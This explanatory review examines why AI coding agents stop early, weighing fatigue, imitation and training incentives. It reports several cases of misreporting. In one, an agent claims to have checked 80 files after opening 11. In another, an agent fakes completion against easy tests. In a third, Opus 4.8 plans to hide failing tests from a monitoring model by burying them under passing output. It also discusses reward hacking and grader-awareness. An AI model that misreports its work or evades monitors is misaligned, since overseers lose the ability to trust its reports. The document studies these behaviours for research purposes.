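Marwah and colleagues present "cognitive fatigue" as an analogy and do not claim that the index measures a mechanism inside the model. On that reading, the index detects repetitive text and may be useful for that purpose. It has little bearing on giving up, because a model stuck in repetition keeps writing when it should stop.

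A companion demonstration, *Chatsparent* (Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026), tried two remedies. Inserting the original prompt again lowered the index from 0.36 to 0.32, and adding a one-line check every 30 tokens lowered it to 0.31. *Chatsparent* calls the second remedy a pause, but it gives the model more text to process and no idle time. The figures come from a single question, and a lower index does not necessarily mean better answers.

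### Skipped work in the first answer

If skipped work came from tiredness, it should be rare at the start of a session and more common later. Ma and Liu tested models at both ends, though with different tasks. For the start of a session, they asked GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model for long answers with no earlier conversation. When asked for a 1,000-word essay, GPT-4o wrote 326 words and DeepSeek wrote 130. GPT-4o also gave five items when asked for at least eight, and left out two of the five topics in a question about quantum mechanics.

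The models could have written more. When Ma and Liu added an instruction to be as thorough as possible, the essays grew to 988 and 712 words. They changed the randomness of the output at the same time, so the instruction may not explain all of the increase. The one exception was GPT-4o's list, which got slightly shorter.

In a test of long conversations, the models received 12 facts to remember, followed by 400 to 800 words of distracting text per turn. GPT-4o still had all 12 facts right when the test stopped at turn 142, and DeepSeek had them right at turn 200. So the models skipped work at the start of a session but still recalled every fact after a very long conversation, which is the opposite of what tiredness predicts.

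The study is too small to show how common either result is, since it used only three requests for long answers. Its two halves also measure different things. Repeating 12 facts takes little effort, and the models could copy them from their own previous summaries. A direct test would compare responses to the same essay request in the first turn and the two-hundredth. Ma and Liu's results show that a model can skip work without having tired, but not whether it skips more later in a conversation.

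### Less reasoning on harder puzzles

Another case looks more like a person giving up. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. At first the models reasoned for longer as the puzzles got harder. Near the point where they began to fail completely, they reasoned for less time, although they had not reached their length limit.

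Critics replied that some of the failures were weak evidence about the models' reasoning. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. At ten tokens per move, the longer list would take over 300,000 tokens, more than the models were allowed to write. It is reasonable for a model to stop early when the full answer won't fit. The critics also pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, so giving up on them is correct.

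These replies weaken the claim that the models could not reason. They don't fully explain why the models' reasoning got shorter on solvable puzzles when there was enough room to write out the solution. Sinha and colleagues note that the models followed the right plan for many steps before going wrong, and attribute the failures to mistakes in carrying it out. Such mistakes would explain wrong answers better than they would explain shorter reasoning.

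Whatever the cause, the models did not get tired. Each puzzle was a separate problem, and the models reasoned less as the puzzles got harder, not as they solved more of them. The human counterpart is discouragement. A model could copy that response from people or acquire it in training, and then show it while its weights stay fixed. The view that nothing in the system tires is therefore consistent with models giving up.

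### Failure rates over time

Tiredness should make failure more likely as a job goes on, so several researchers have looked for such a rise in METR's data on software tasks. Ord proposed a constant failure rate, reasoning that a task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and that longer tasks have more steps. With a constant rate, each AI system has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

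Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that allows the rate to change. If the half-life is one hour, the chance of getting through a task of t hours is

S(t) = 2^(−t^k)

The failure rate is proportional to k·t^(k−1), where k is the shape parameter, so doubling t multiplies the rate by 2^(k−1). With k = 1, the rate stays constant. With k = 0.6, it falls by about a quarter at each doubling, and with k = 1.5, the tiring case, it rises by about 40%.

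| Shape | Failure rate | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.37 | falls steeply | 66% | 50% | 41% | 31% |
| k = 0.6 | falls | 74% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| k = 1 | constant | 84% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| k = 1.5 | rises | 92% | 50% | 14% | 0.4% |

All four curves meet at one hour but differ for much shorter and much longer tasks. A worker who tires does better on short tasks than one who doesn't, and far worse on long ones.

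According to Zhao, Hamilton found values of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Hamilton likens a falling rate to human mortality, which is high in infancy and then low for decades. Ord accepted the analysis and dropped his assumption of a constant rate, concluding that AI agents do better than he had thought on very long tasks and worse on short ones.

METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time. If the failure rate were constant, they would be about three times shorter. In the formula above, a factor of four corresponds to k ≈ 0.82 and a factor of six to k ≈ 0.63, both within Hamilton's range. This check is rough, and it is not independent, because it uses METR's data and METR fitted a different type of curve to them.

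This measure must be picking up something other than tiredness. Hamilton's value for people, who certainly tire, was about 0.37, which suggests that their failure rate falls even faster than the models'. Taken at face value, a falling rate is the opposite of fatigue, so the measure would imply that people tire less than the models.

One possible explanation is the mix of easy and hard tasks that Zhao warns about. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and a model has an 82% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and an 18% chance for each hour of a hard one. Its overall success rate is 50% at one hour, 35% at two and 23% at four. These rates are very close to the curve for k = 0.6, even though the failure rate is constant within every task.

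The curves also measure time by how long a task takes people, which can differ greatly from the time a model spends. Ord gives the example of rote mathematics, which takes people an extremely long time and AI systems hardly any. Even a rising failure rate would not establish tiredness, since the later parts of a task may be harder and earlier mistakes may lead to new ones. Zhao's comparison of repeated runs, which was evidence against a falling failure rate in the older data, does not rule out either explanation.

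METR's success rates also don't separate wrong answers from tasks that the model abandoned partway through. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* measures quitting directly, using a version of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At any of 20 steps, the models could take the small reward and end the run, or wait for the larger one.

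Across 84,540 runs with eight models, the model took the small reward in 17.6% of runs, and in more than a third of those it did so at the first step. The stopping rate was nearly constant throughout the run for some models, such as Claude 3 Haiku, and highest at the start for others. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second peak late in the run, which is the only pattern here that resembles tiring.

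That late peak is weak evidence of an effort limit. Each step required only a short reply, so little work could build up, and the model saw the current step number, which could cue it to act like someone who has waited a long time. The assigned role also mattered. Models' odds of quitting at a given step were 8.65 times as high when they were told to play a child as when they were told to play an adult. Pooling such different roles can distort how the stopping rate appears to change from step to step, just as pooling tasks does.

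### The four tests applied to models

The first test is whether output falls with time on task, and in many models accuracy does fall. But time on task is rarely the only thing that changes, because the history also changes as the work goes on. When Sinha and colleagues kept the history free of errors, the decline almost disappeared in the largest models over 100 turns. Accuracy scores don't show whether models also attempt less work late in a session.

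Removing old turns immediately improved accuracy in the running-total task, but an idle hour should not help if the argument from fixed weights is right. None of these experiments included an idle period, though that prediction would be easy to test.

Text from one task could influence a different task if both share a context. Ma and Liu's models correctly answered questions about their 12 facts after reading tens of thousands of words on other subjects. But reading differs from working, so a proper test would give a model hours of demanding work and then switch it to an unrelated task.

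None of these studies varied the stakes, but some changed the instructions. Asking for thoroughness roughly tripled the length of GPT-4o's essay, so the model could write more than it did in the short version. Instructions helped less with self-conditioning. When Sinha and colleagues told models to check their earlier totals at every turn, one family improved at first and then did worse, because the checking filled its context window. Models that already reasoned before answering gained almost nothing and sometimes made mistakes while checking. Instructions can thus get a model to do work it skipped, but they help much less with work that it attempts and gets wrong.

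## The view that training and product settings teach early stopping

If published text contains little quitting and nothing inside a computer tires, coding agents may drop tasks halfway because of how companies train and run them. In post-training, developers reward models for high scores and sometimes for low costs. Products then run the models under settings that limit how much they reason or write. On this view, an agent quits early because doing so earned high scores in training or because its current settings lead it to.

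Users have complained of laziness since GPT-4 in 2023. They could see a chatbot's short answer at once, but an agent may work for hours with nobody watching. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, uses "laziness" for models that stop working on a problem too soon, give incomplete answers or cut corners. This is broader than early stopping, because an agent can cut corners on every step and still finish the task.

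### Penalties on length

Long outputs cost money and keep users waiting, so a developer may subtract a charge for length from the score used in reinforcement learning:

score = value of the result − c × number of tokens

Suppose training gives 1 point for a correct result and subtracts 0.01 points per 1,000 tokens. An agent has a draft that is right 90% of the time. Another 20,000 tokens of checking would raise that to 95%, adding 0.05 points on average but incurring a 0.20-point penalty. Runs that end with the unchecked draft score higher on average, so training makes stopping there more likely. If a hidden bug matters ten times as much to a user as the scoring assumes, that user would want the check, because it would be worth 0.50 points to them.

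The penalty for extra work may suit the tasks used in training but cause problems on others. If the training tasks are mostly short and extra work on them is rarely worthwhile, the agent may learn a general habit of stopping early. It may then apply that habit to a long project, even though the user has told it to keep going for small gains.

Aditya Singhal, who works on AI agents at Amazon, gave a similar explanation in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, a Fortune article (Nolan, 2026). He said models learned to write at length because the people who graded answers for training preferred long ones, which look more thorough. Long answers are expensive, so developers then pushed models to be concise. If they push too hard, he said, models do less than users asked without saying so. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, told Nolan that developers train models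 to solve problems without too much computing "for obvious economic reasons", and that this can conflict with users' instructions. Neither pointed to a particular penalty or a measurement of its effect.

A length penalty resembles Kurzban and colleagues' opportunity-cost account of tiredness. A developer's computers could be serving other customers, and the penalty reflects that in the agent's score. But a fixed penalty per token gives an agent no reason to slow down as work accumulates. Stopping doesn't recover the tokens it has already used, so only the penalty and likely benefit of the next ones should matter. It should quit when progress looks unlikely, however long it has been working. If the penalty instead grew with the square of the length, each token would lower the score by more than the last, and the agent could learn a stopping rate that rises as it works, like a tired person's.

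To test whether length penalties cause early stopping, a developer could train several copies of one model with different penalties, including none, and give them all the same long tasks. If the penalties are the cause, copies trained with larger ones should leave more work undone, even when they are told that length doesn't matter. Shorter output alone wouldn't show early stopping, since a copy might have learned to do the same work in fewer words.

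### Graders that check only part of the work

Reinforcement learning needs a grader, which is a program, a model or a person that scores each attempt. For coding tasks, the grader is often a set of tests. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the tests cover three. An agent that meets only those three gets the same score as one that meets all ten, and a length penalty would give it a higher score. If the agent can't see the tests, its best strategy is to guess which requirements they cover and stop after meeting those.

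In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Yuqian Fu describes this behavior from experience training and evaluating such agents. The agent would reason about which tests the evaluation was likely to run, write a couple of easy ones, and declare the task done as soon as they passed. It left unusual inputs untested and never met the real requirement. When asked for a document or something similar, the agent guessed roughly what the user expected and handed over something barely acceptable after very few steps, although it could have done much better.

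Fu cites an extreme example from MONA, a Google DeepMind project, in which an agent had to write a test and then a program to pass it. The agent learned to test only whether the program returned an empty list when given an empty list, and then wrote a program that always returns an empty list. The test was correct but incomplete, and the program passed it but did very badly on tests the agent had not written.

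Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring to score well without doing the task. A hacking agent might rewrite a test so that it always passes, write the expected answers directly into its code, or tamper with the program that computes the score. Fu's agents did none of this. They wrote genuine tests and code, but the tests were too easy to pass. A monitor for cheating would detect nothing wrong. Bengio uses the term more loosely and counts this kind of laziness as reward hacking.

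Partial grading would also help explain a case that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described to Fortune. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80 files and told it to flag the problems in each one and fix what it could. As Nolan retells it, Claude said it had done all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11.

A length penalty could explain why the agent stopped after 11 files, but admitting that it had stopped would have taken fewer words than a report on all 80. A grader that reads the final report without checking which files the agent opened would reward both stopping early and the false claim. These explanations are guesses about one second-hand anecdote, and nobody has traced its cause. OpenAI has acknowledged a related fault in its coding agent, Codex, which sometimes claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as changing code that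 did not exist. More work would not have completed those tasks, so saving effort can't fully explain the false claims.

An agent might also stop because it overrates its work, even if it is not trying to satisfy a grader. In a post on building harnesses for long coding jobs, Anthropic reports that agents confidently praise their own mediocre output. At first, a separate Claude agent assigned to check the work found real faults but decided they were not a big deal and approved it anyway. This agent had not written the code, so a wish to be finished with its own task does not explain its leniency well.

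Fu has better grounds for blaming guesses about the grader, because the agents wrote those guesses down in their reasoning. But Fu does not say how often this happened, and calls the cause unclear. Fu also cites OpenAI's estimate that, in ordinary use, GPT-5 believed it might be being tested in about 10% of conversations, and GPT-5.1 in about 4%. If early stopping is much more common than that, suspicion of a test can explain only part of it. An agent could still have learned in training to do only as much as a grader would notice, and keep doing so when it doesn't suspect a test.

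An experimenter could give an agent the same task twice, telling it the first time that a reviewer will test every requirement and the second time that the reviewer will read only the summary. An agent that does only as much as it guesses the reviewer will check should do more the first time, while one that overrates its work should do about the same amount both times. To show that training taught the habit, a developer would have to train two copies of the agent on the same tasks, testing every requirement for one copy and a third of them for the other.

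### Training near the end of the context window

A limited context window can also teach an agent to finish early. In training, long runs increasingly reach the limit, which for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 200,000 tokens, and a run that gets cut off may receive no reward. For example, an agent's work might pass 70% of the time if it stopped now and 90% of the time if it finished the remaining work. If continuing carries a 30% risk of running out of room first, it succeeds only 0.7 × 90% = 63% of the time, so stopping is better. With plenty of room, it succeeds 90% of the time, so continuing is better. An agent that cannot tell how much room is left has to treat both cases alike, and may learn to stop with most of the window unused.

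Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 with precise information about how much of its context window it had used. The model learned to wrap up as the limit approached and to keep reasoning more persistently when the limit was far away. Anthropic found this effective against laziness when combined with other measures, but it gives no figures and does not isolate the effect of the context information. Still, this is direct evidence that a developer deliberately trains a model when to stop.

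A similar awareness had worse effects in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, calls the problem "context anxiety". When the model estimated that it was near the end of its context window, it summarized its progress, took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete, even when it had plenty of room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though it gave very precise figures.

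Cognition's engineers found that warnings at the start of the prompt were not enough, so they added reminders at the end. They had more success when they turned on a version of the model with a context window of one million tokens but capped its use at 200,000, after which the model worked normally.

This makes tiredness an unlikely explanation. The model had no more usable room than before and no less work to do, but the limit appeared much further away. Cognition published no before-and-after figures, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The model also wrote more summaries when its window was shorter, and in some cases used more tokens on them than on solving the problem, which would be unlikely if it were trying to save effort.

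The behavior called "anxiety" requires only that a model has learned to finish when room is short and underestimates how much room is left. It doesn't require the human feeling that the word names. If the estimate were correct, the same learned rule would produce the behavior Anthropic wanted from Haiku.

Anthropic saw the same problem when it used Sonnet 4.5 for long coding jobs. Replacing the older part of the history with a summary did not fix it, so the harness had to start a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly lacked the behavior, and Anthropic dropped the restarts. Both models learned from human text, so the difference between them probably comes more from post-training than from imitating people. But both may have inherited the trait, with Anthropic then training it out of one of them.

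The context window limit cannot directly explain every early stop. People who give Claude Opus 4.6 large tasks have seen it stop for unconvincing reasons long before the limit, even with a million-token window. In some cases it checked the user's stopping condition, found that the work did not yet meet it, and stopped anyway. Training with shorter windows might have taught a habit that carries over to longer ones, but length penalties or partial grading could produce the same behavior.

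An experimenter could separate these causes by pausing an agent at one point in a task and telling different copies that they have different amounts of context left. If context training is responsible, the stopping rate should change with the stated amount. If the rate stays the same, the stops must have another cause.

### Effort settings and the Claude Code case

Product settings can change how much a model does without further training. A lower effort setting reduces the planning and checking that might have revealed unfinished work. A system prompt that asks for short answers can have a similar effect. If a setting causes early stopping, the behavior should appear as soon as someone changes the setting and disappear when they change it back.

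Something close to this happened with Claude Code in the spring of 2026. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, published an audit of her team's logs on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. According to Clubic's *AMD tire à vue sur Anthropic*, the logs covered 6,852 sessions, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 reasoning blocks. Laurenzo concluded that nobody could trust Claude with complex engineering any longer. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* adds that she dated the decline to February and that Claude had generated the report.

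Highload's *Claude Code* reports the team's finding that Claude went from reading code 6.6 times on average before making a change to reading it twice. The team also used a stop hook, a script that runs when the agent tries to finish, to look for phrases that suggested it was giving up, avoiding responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, the script flagged nothing before early March and about ten cases a day afterwards. Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code "Flops" After Update, Thinking Depth Plummets 67%* (2026) gives a total of 173 cases and a 67% fall in the depth of reasoning.

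Few of the 173 cases were plain early stopping. *Agent Scope Evasion*, an unofficial summary by Knowledge Space, lists 73 cases in which the agent denied responsibility for a problem, for example by calling it an "existing issue". The agent asked whether to continue in 40 cases and stopped prematurely in 18, about one a day. The number of reads before a change is better evidence of reduced work because it is based on the agent's actions rather than its phrases, though it could also shift if the team's tasks changed.

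Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to the audit and copied his answer to the Hacker News discussion *Issue*. He named two changes that could have reduced reasoning. On February 9, Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how long it reasons. On March 3, Anthropic made medium effort the default. Laurenzo had also linked the decline to an update that hid the agent's reasoning from users. Cherny answered that the update changed only the display, and that the missing text in the stored logs had probably affected the analysis.

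Later that month, Anthropic published its own investigation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the wider complaints to three changes and dated the new default one day later than Cherny had.

| Change | In force in 2026 | Effect | Fit with Laurenzo's audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent | Fits the flagged phrases, which began in early March |
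| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | The agent became forgetful and repetitive | Could affect only the last days of the logs |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | 3% drop on one evaluation | Came after the audit |

Anthropic lowered the default effort level because high effort sometimes made the agent think for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In its own tests, medium effort was only slightly worse and much faster. Anthropic told users about the setting in the product and let them raise it, but most kept the default.

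The fault came from an attempt to cut costs. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Instead it did so on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anyone testing whether rest helped the agent would have found that an hour's break made it worse, but only because the software had deleted part of its history. The idle time itself had no effect on the model.

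The instruction to write less allowed 25 words between uses of tools and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no harm in weeks of internal testing. It then removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This is good evidence that the instruction caused the drop, but the drop was small and concerned the quality of the work, not how often the agent quit. Nolan mentions the attempt at concision when explaining Laurenzo's findings, but given the dates, it cannot have caused them.

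The lower default explains at most part of the audit's findings, because by the audit's estimate reasoning had already fallen by about 67% in late February, before the default changed. Adaptive thinking fits that date better, but so does the arrival of Opus 4.6. The sessions from January, when Laurenzo was still satisfied, must have used an earlier model. Wallstreetcn also reports a 122-fold rise in the team's costs, which suggests that the team's workload had changed a great deal too.

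Users disagreed about whether the settings caused the problem. In *Issue*, a commenter who claimed to have written the report said that the problem persisted at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off, and accused Anthropic of rationing reasoning when demand was high. Another commenter said that nearly the same settings had restored the old performance but used up the subscription's allowance faster. Anthropic denies ever intentionally degrading its models. Other users noticed no decline, and one complained that Claude was rushing to fix things nobody had asked it to fix.

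Some bad sessions had not used the lower default. Cherny, writing as bcherny, reported on five transcripts from one user, all at high effort. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while its answers were correct on turns with deep reasoning. Adaptive thinking had let the model determine how much to reason, and it had reasoned too little.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the three changes did not affect the model's weights. Where those changes were responsible, Claude's work got worse and then recovered without Claude learning anything new from people or resting. The changes do not explain every case of an agent stopping too soon. In *Claude 4.7 is ignoring stop hooks*, a user describes Opus 4.7 repeatedly finishing without running tests that a stop hook required. Anthropic had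 already raised the default again and repaired the fault before it released that model.

### Separating training from human example

Imitation of people may still matter, because reinforcement learning strengthens only behavior that a model already produces at least occasionally. An agent can't be rewarded for stopping after an easy test until it writes an easy test and stops. Programmers also write tests they know will pass, skim files and call a bug someone else's problem, and some of the text they leave behind ends up in pretraining data. Post-training might therefore be strengthening excuses and habits that the model first learned from people.

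One commenter in *Issue* suggested that messy code brings out a "screw it" attitude in Claude because Claude imitates human behavior. Another reported that Claude had begun to write that it had been "burning too many tokens". People do not measure their own work in tokens, so this wording can hardly come from older human writing and must come from post-training, the agent's instructions or recent text about AI.

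A simple model shows how the two sources could combine. Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. For a single choice between stopping and continuing, the best balance between score and penalty is

odds of stopping after training = odds before training × e^(A/β)

A is how much higher stopping scores than continuing, and β is the strength of the penalty for changing. Suppose the rewards multiply the odds of stopping by ten. A model that started with a 1% stopping rate ends up at about 9%, while one that started at 0.1% ends up at about 1%. The final rate depends on both the inherited habit and the reward, and no reward would create a tendency to stop in a model that had none.

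The objection therefore weakens the claim that training creates early stopping, but not the claim that training determines how common it is. Finished books and articles contain little quitting, so the inherited rate is probably low. If agents quit often, the rewards or settings must have raised that rate considerably.

Researchers could measure both parts by comparing one model after pretraining, after imitation of good answers, and early and late in reinforcement learning. Every version would need the same harness and the same history. The task would have to be simple, such as going through 80 short files, because a model that has only been pretrained follows instructions poorly and might stop only because it had lost track of the task. The researchers could show each version a record in which an agent has opened 11 of the files, and count how often that version then declares the job done.

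If the pretrained model wrongly reports that a job is done as often as the finished agent does, the habit comes from the pretraining text. If the rate rises during reinforcement learning, that training has strengthened the habit. Repeating the training without a length penalty, or with a grader that checks every file, would show which reward caused the increase.

The closest evidence comes from work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, which Fu summarizes. They compared earlier and later versions of a model during reinforcement learning aimed only at capability. The later versions acted more on what they thought the grader wanted, even when the user or developer intended something else. Their honesty also depended more on what they thought the grader rewarded. This supports the claim that training strengthens the tendency to work for a grader. But these results do not cover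 unfinished tasks, and a comparison within reinforcement learning cannot show how much of a habit came from pretraining.

Fu also cites an OpenAI result that fits coding work less well. During a similar run, the share of cases in which the model said it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, which are closer to ordinary coding tasks. A model can take a grader into account without saying so, but these figures do not show that it does so when writing code.

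Even in pretraining, a model could pick up early stopping from earlier models as well as from people. Anthropic says Haiku 4.5's training data includes conversations from Claude users who agreed to their use and data the company generated itself. To test whether human examples are necessary, a developer would have to remove AI-written text and records of people abandoning work from the pretraining data, then apply the usual post-training. If the resulting agent still left files unopened as often as before, its rewards and settings would be enough to explain the habit.

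## Whether words of weariness and boredom go with less work

A language model that writes "I need a break" may only be repeating a phrase it learned from people, or the phrase may come from an internal condition that also makes it do less. In the second case, the model should stop early more often when it expresses weariness; in the first, it should not.

A higher rate of early stopping in sessions with words of weariness would not show that weariness causes the stopping, though, because a task that is going badly can lead to both. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sessions go badly. Of these, 30% contain words of weariness and 40% end early. Of the 800 that go well, 2.5% contain such words and 5% end early. Suppose also that within each group, sessions with and without these words are equally likely to end early. Across all 1,000 sessions, 31% of those with weary words would still end early, compared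 with 10% of the rest.

Writing weary words might also cause a model to stop working. A model's output becomes part of the text it continues, and people who write that they are exhausted sometimes quit soon afterwards. A fair test would add or delete weary words in sessions that are otherwise going equally well, then compare how often the model stops.

An agent may or may not complain, and it may finish the work or stop early, which gives four combinations. In most ordinary sessions, it finishes without complaint. It may also stop early without complaint, as Claude reportedly did when it opened 11 of 80 files and delivered a report on all of them. Or it may complain and keep working, or complain and stop. Only complaining and then stopping would suggest that the complaints reflect a limit, and good examples of that are scarce.

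### Bedtime advice and principled excuses

Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists complaints from people who tried the model before release. One was that the model hesitated too much and stopped early. It often paused to ask unnecessary questions or, in "a strange recurring issue", told the user to go to bed.

The advice treats the user as the one who needs rest, although it otherwise looks like tired talk accompanied by less work. People also use such advice to end a conversation politely, so the model could have learned it from them as a closing phrase. Training a model to care about users' wellbeing might encourage it too. The card has no count of these incidents and no record of whether they came late at night, late in a long session, or with work unfinished. If the advice depended on the time of day, it would probably be about the user, but if it appeared at ten in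 the morning after hours of work, the length of the session would be a better explanation.

Anthropic adds that none of the pilot feedback is entirely new compared with earlier models, and that some of it conflicts with more precise measurements. The bedtime reports therefore show that the behavior occurs, but not that it predicts less work.

A second passage in the card appears to offer stronger evidence. Anthropic gave a near-final draft to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and asked it to compare the draft with the company's internal discussions. Its review describes a pattern prominent in those discussions, in which Opus 4.8 stopped early and presented this as a principled limitation, with "reported interpretability evidence suggesting awareness of the shortcut". Interpretability research examines a model's internal activity rather than its output. The review recommends linking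 this pattern more explicitly to the pilot feedback.

The card's interpretability section contains no measurements or examples of the pattern and no description of the internal signal. Anthropic calls the review broadly reasonable, but the only public evidence is one clause in which a model summarizes discussions that outsiders cannot read.

The section does show what such evidence could look like. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many "features", each tending to respond to one concept. When a user asked Opus 4.8 to describe an image but didn't attach one, the model invented a description. Its written reasoning never mentioned that the image was missing, but a "missing attachment" feature was active at the time.

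A second method translated the model's internal activity into short descriptions at fifty random points in each of tens of thousands of training episodes. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions suggested that the model was taking a grader into account, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned one. Anthropic does not trust this method to give precise rates.

If comparable evidence for early stopping holds up, it would give reason to doubt a model's own explanations for stopping. When a model's output gives a principle as the reason for stopping, but its internal activity represents stopping as a shortcut, the stated reason is not the real one. That mismatch would not show that the real reason is exhaustion, because training that rewards finishing quickly could also produce it, as could imitating people who make excuses.

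In one incident, Opus 4.8 produced extra output so that it could stop. A second model was reading the last 400 kilobytes of the session and telling Opus 4.8 to continue whenever it saw failing tests. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind these messages and concluded that the instruction to continue was wrong. It then planned to avoid the word "failed" and to print enough passing results to push earlier failures out of the second model's view. A person too tired to continue would be unlikely to do this extra work. Opus 4.8's wording was part of a plan to end the task, and it would have misled anyone monitoring the text for signs of trouble.

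### Complaints while the work goes on

The same card also describes the opposite case, in which a model expressed exasperation but kept working. During training, Opus 4.8 had to determine which local network names its code should recognize. It announced a final answer, changed its mind, wrote "I'm going to STOP second-guessing", and then reconsidered again. It swore and said it was moving on, but returned to the same question.

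To track such episodes, Anthropic sampled 2,000 transcripts at regular intervals and had a language model classify their emotional tone. It rated 22% as frustrated, compared with 18% for Opus 4.7. Swearing and prolonged indecision were most common earlier in training and became rarer by the end. Nothing in the training penalized the model for expressing frustration, so Anthropic believes the frustration itself declined, and not just the words for it. The company does not report whether the frustrated episodes ended sooner or had worse results, so these figures don't show whether expressing frustration goes with less work.

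In ordinary use, failure at a task seems to prompt most of the negative language. Anthropic analyzed about 40,000 conversations with Opus 4.8 in its chat product and about as many in Claude Code. In the chat product, 2.6% showed negative emotion, and task failure was the cause in 92.3% of these. In Claude Code, the share was about 2.3%, and repeated failure was again the main cause. Anthropic hid very small categories to protect privacy, so the analysis could miss rare cases of apparent tiredness or boredom. But if failure causes nearly all the negative language, that language should be more common in unfinished sessions even if it doesn't influence whether the model stops.

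An experiment on tedious work controlled the conditions more closely. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Imas describes 3,680 sessions that he, Andrew Hall and Jeremy Nguyen ran with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model played "Worker C" on a four-person team and summarized a technical document under strict rules. In half the sessions, the manager quickly accepted the work and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's manner, and whether poor performers might be shut down and replaced.

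Afterwards, the models rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Those given the grinding version expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system, by about 0.1 to 0.3 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 0.6 standard deviations, which is medium to large by common convention. Pay and the manager's manner made no big difference. In short opinion pieces the models wrote at the end, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words most typical of the grinding version.

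The result shows that working conditions can change what a model writes about work, but it does not isolate the effect of boredom. The grinding condition combined repetition with unfair treatment and a longer history, and any of these could have prompted the complaints. Adding a group whose managers explained each of the five or six rejections would help separate the effect of tedium from that of unfairness. The models may also have recognized the setup as a study, and Imas reports clear signs of this in some of their writing.

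The researchers report the models' attitudes, not how much work they did or how well they did it. They say disaffected agents might shirk or sabotage tasks, but leave that question to later research. One note that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for a future copy of itself suggests the opposite. In it, Gemini 3 Pro warned of arbitrary rules and of having no voice, then advised the copy to "simply execute the task as given".

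The researchers also used such notes to separate the complaints from the work. In a smaller follow-up, they gave new agents notes from agents that had done the grinding work, then had the new agents do the easy version. The new agents also expressed less faith in the system. Reading about another agent's experience was enough to produce this effect, much as other people's wrong sums lowered accuracy in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. The researchers accept that the agents may be playing a role, adopting the views of the kind of person who does grinding work.

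### Models offered a way out

Most assistants must answer every message, so a model that would rather leave can only say so or do the work badly. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) tested three ways of letting a model leave, each in a separate version of the experiment: a tool that ended the conversation, a phrase that ended it, and a question after each turn asking whether the model wanted to leave. Three openly available models responded to every user message in a large set of real chatbot conversations.

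The models left 0.28% to 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and method. These figures are probably too high. The earlier replies in each conversation came from a different chatbot, which can raise the rate up to fourfold, and 22% of the exits recorded by direct questioning were false positives. After correcting for both, Ensign and colleagues estimate a rate of 0.06% to 7%.

To find out why models leave conversations, the researchers examined 8,319 that Qwen2.5-7B had ended. The situations included abuse, harmful requests, disgusting topics, confusion about who was the assistant, and users who repeated a request after the model had refused it. Their list, which they call incomplete, has no category for boredom or tiredness after long work.

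It does have a category for appeals to the model's pity. A typical prompt tells the model that it sounds tired and asks whether it ever gets to rest. The researchers sent these prompts as opening messages, before the model had done any work. A model that leaves at that point is responding to the suggestion of tiredness, as one would expect from a system trained on stories about exhausted people.

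The clearest example of a model using discouraged words and also stopping again comes from Qwen. After a user correctly pointed out an error, the model acknowledged it and chose to leave. When asked about its choice, it wrote that it no longer trusted itself to give accurate information. A person might give up for the same reason, but such notes are unreliable evidence of causes. The model was also responding to a correction, so there is no obvious reason a rest would have helped.

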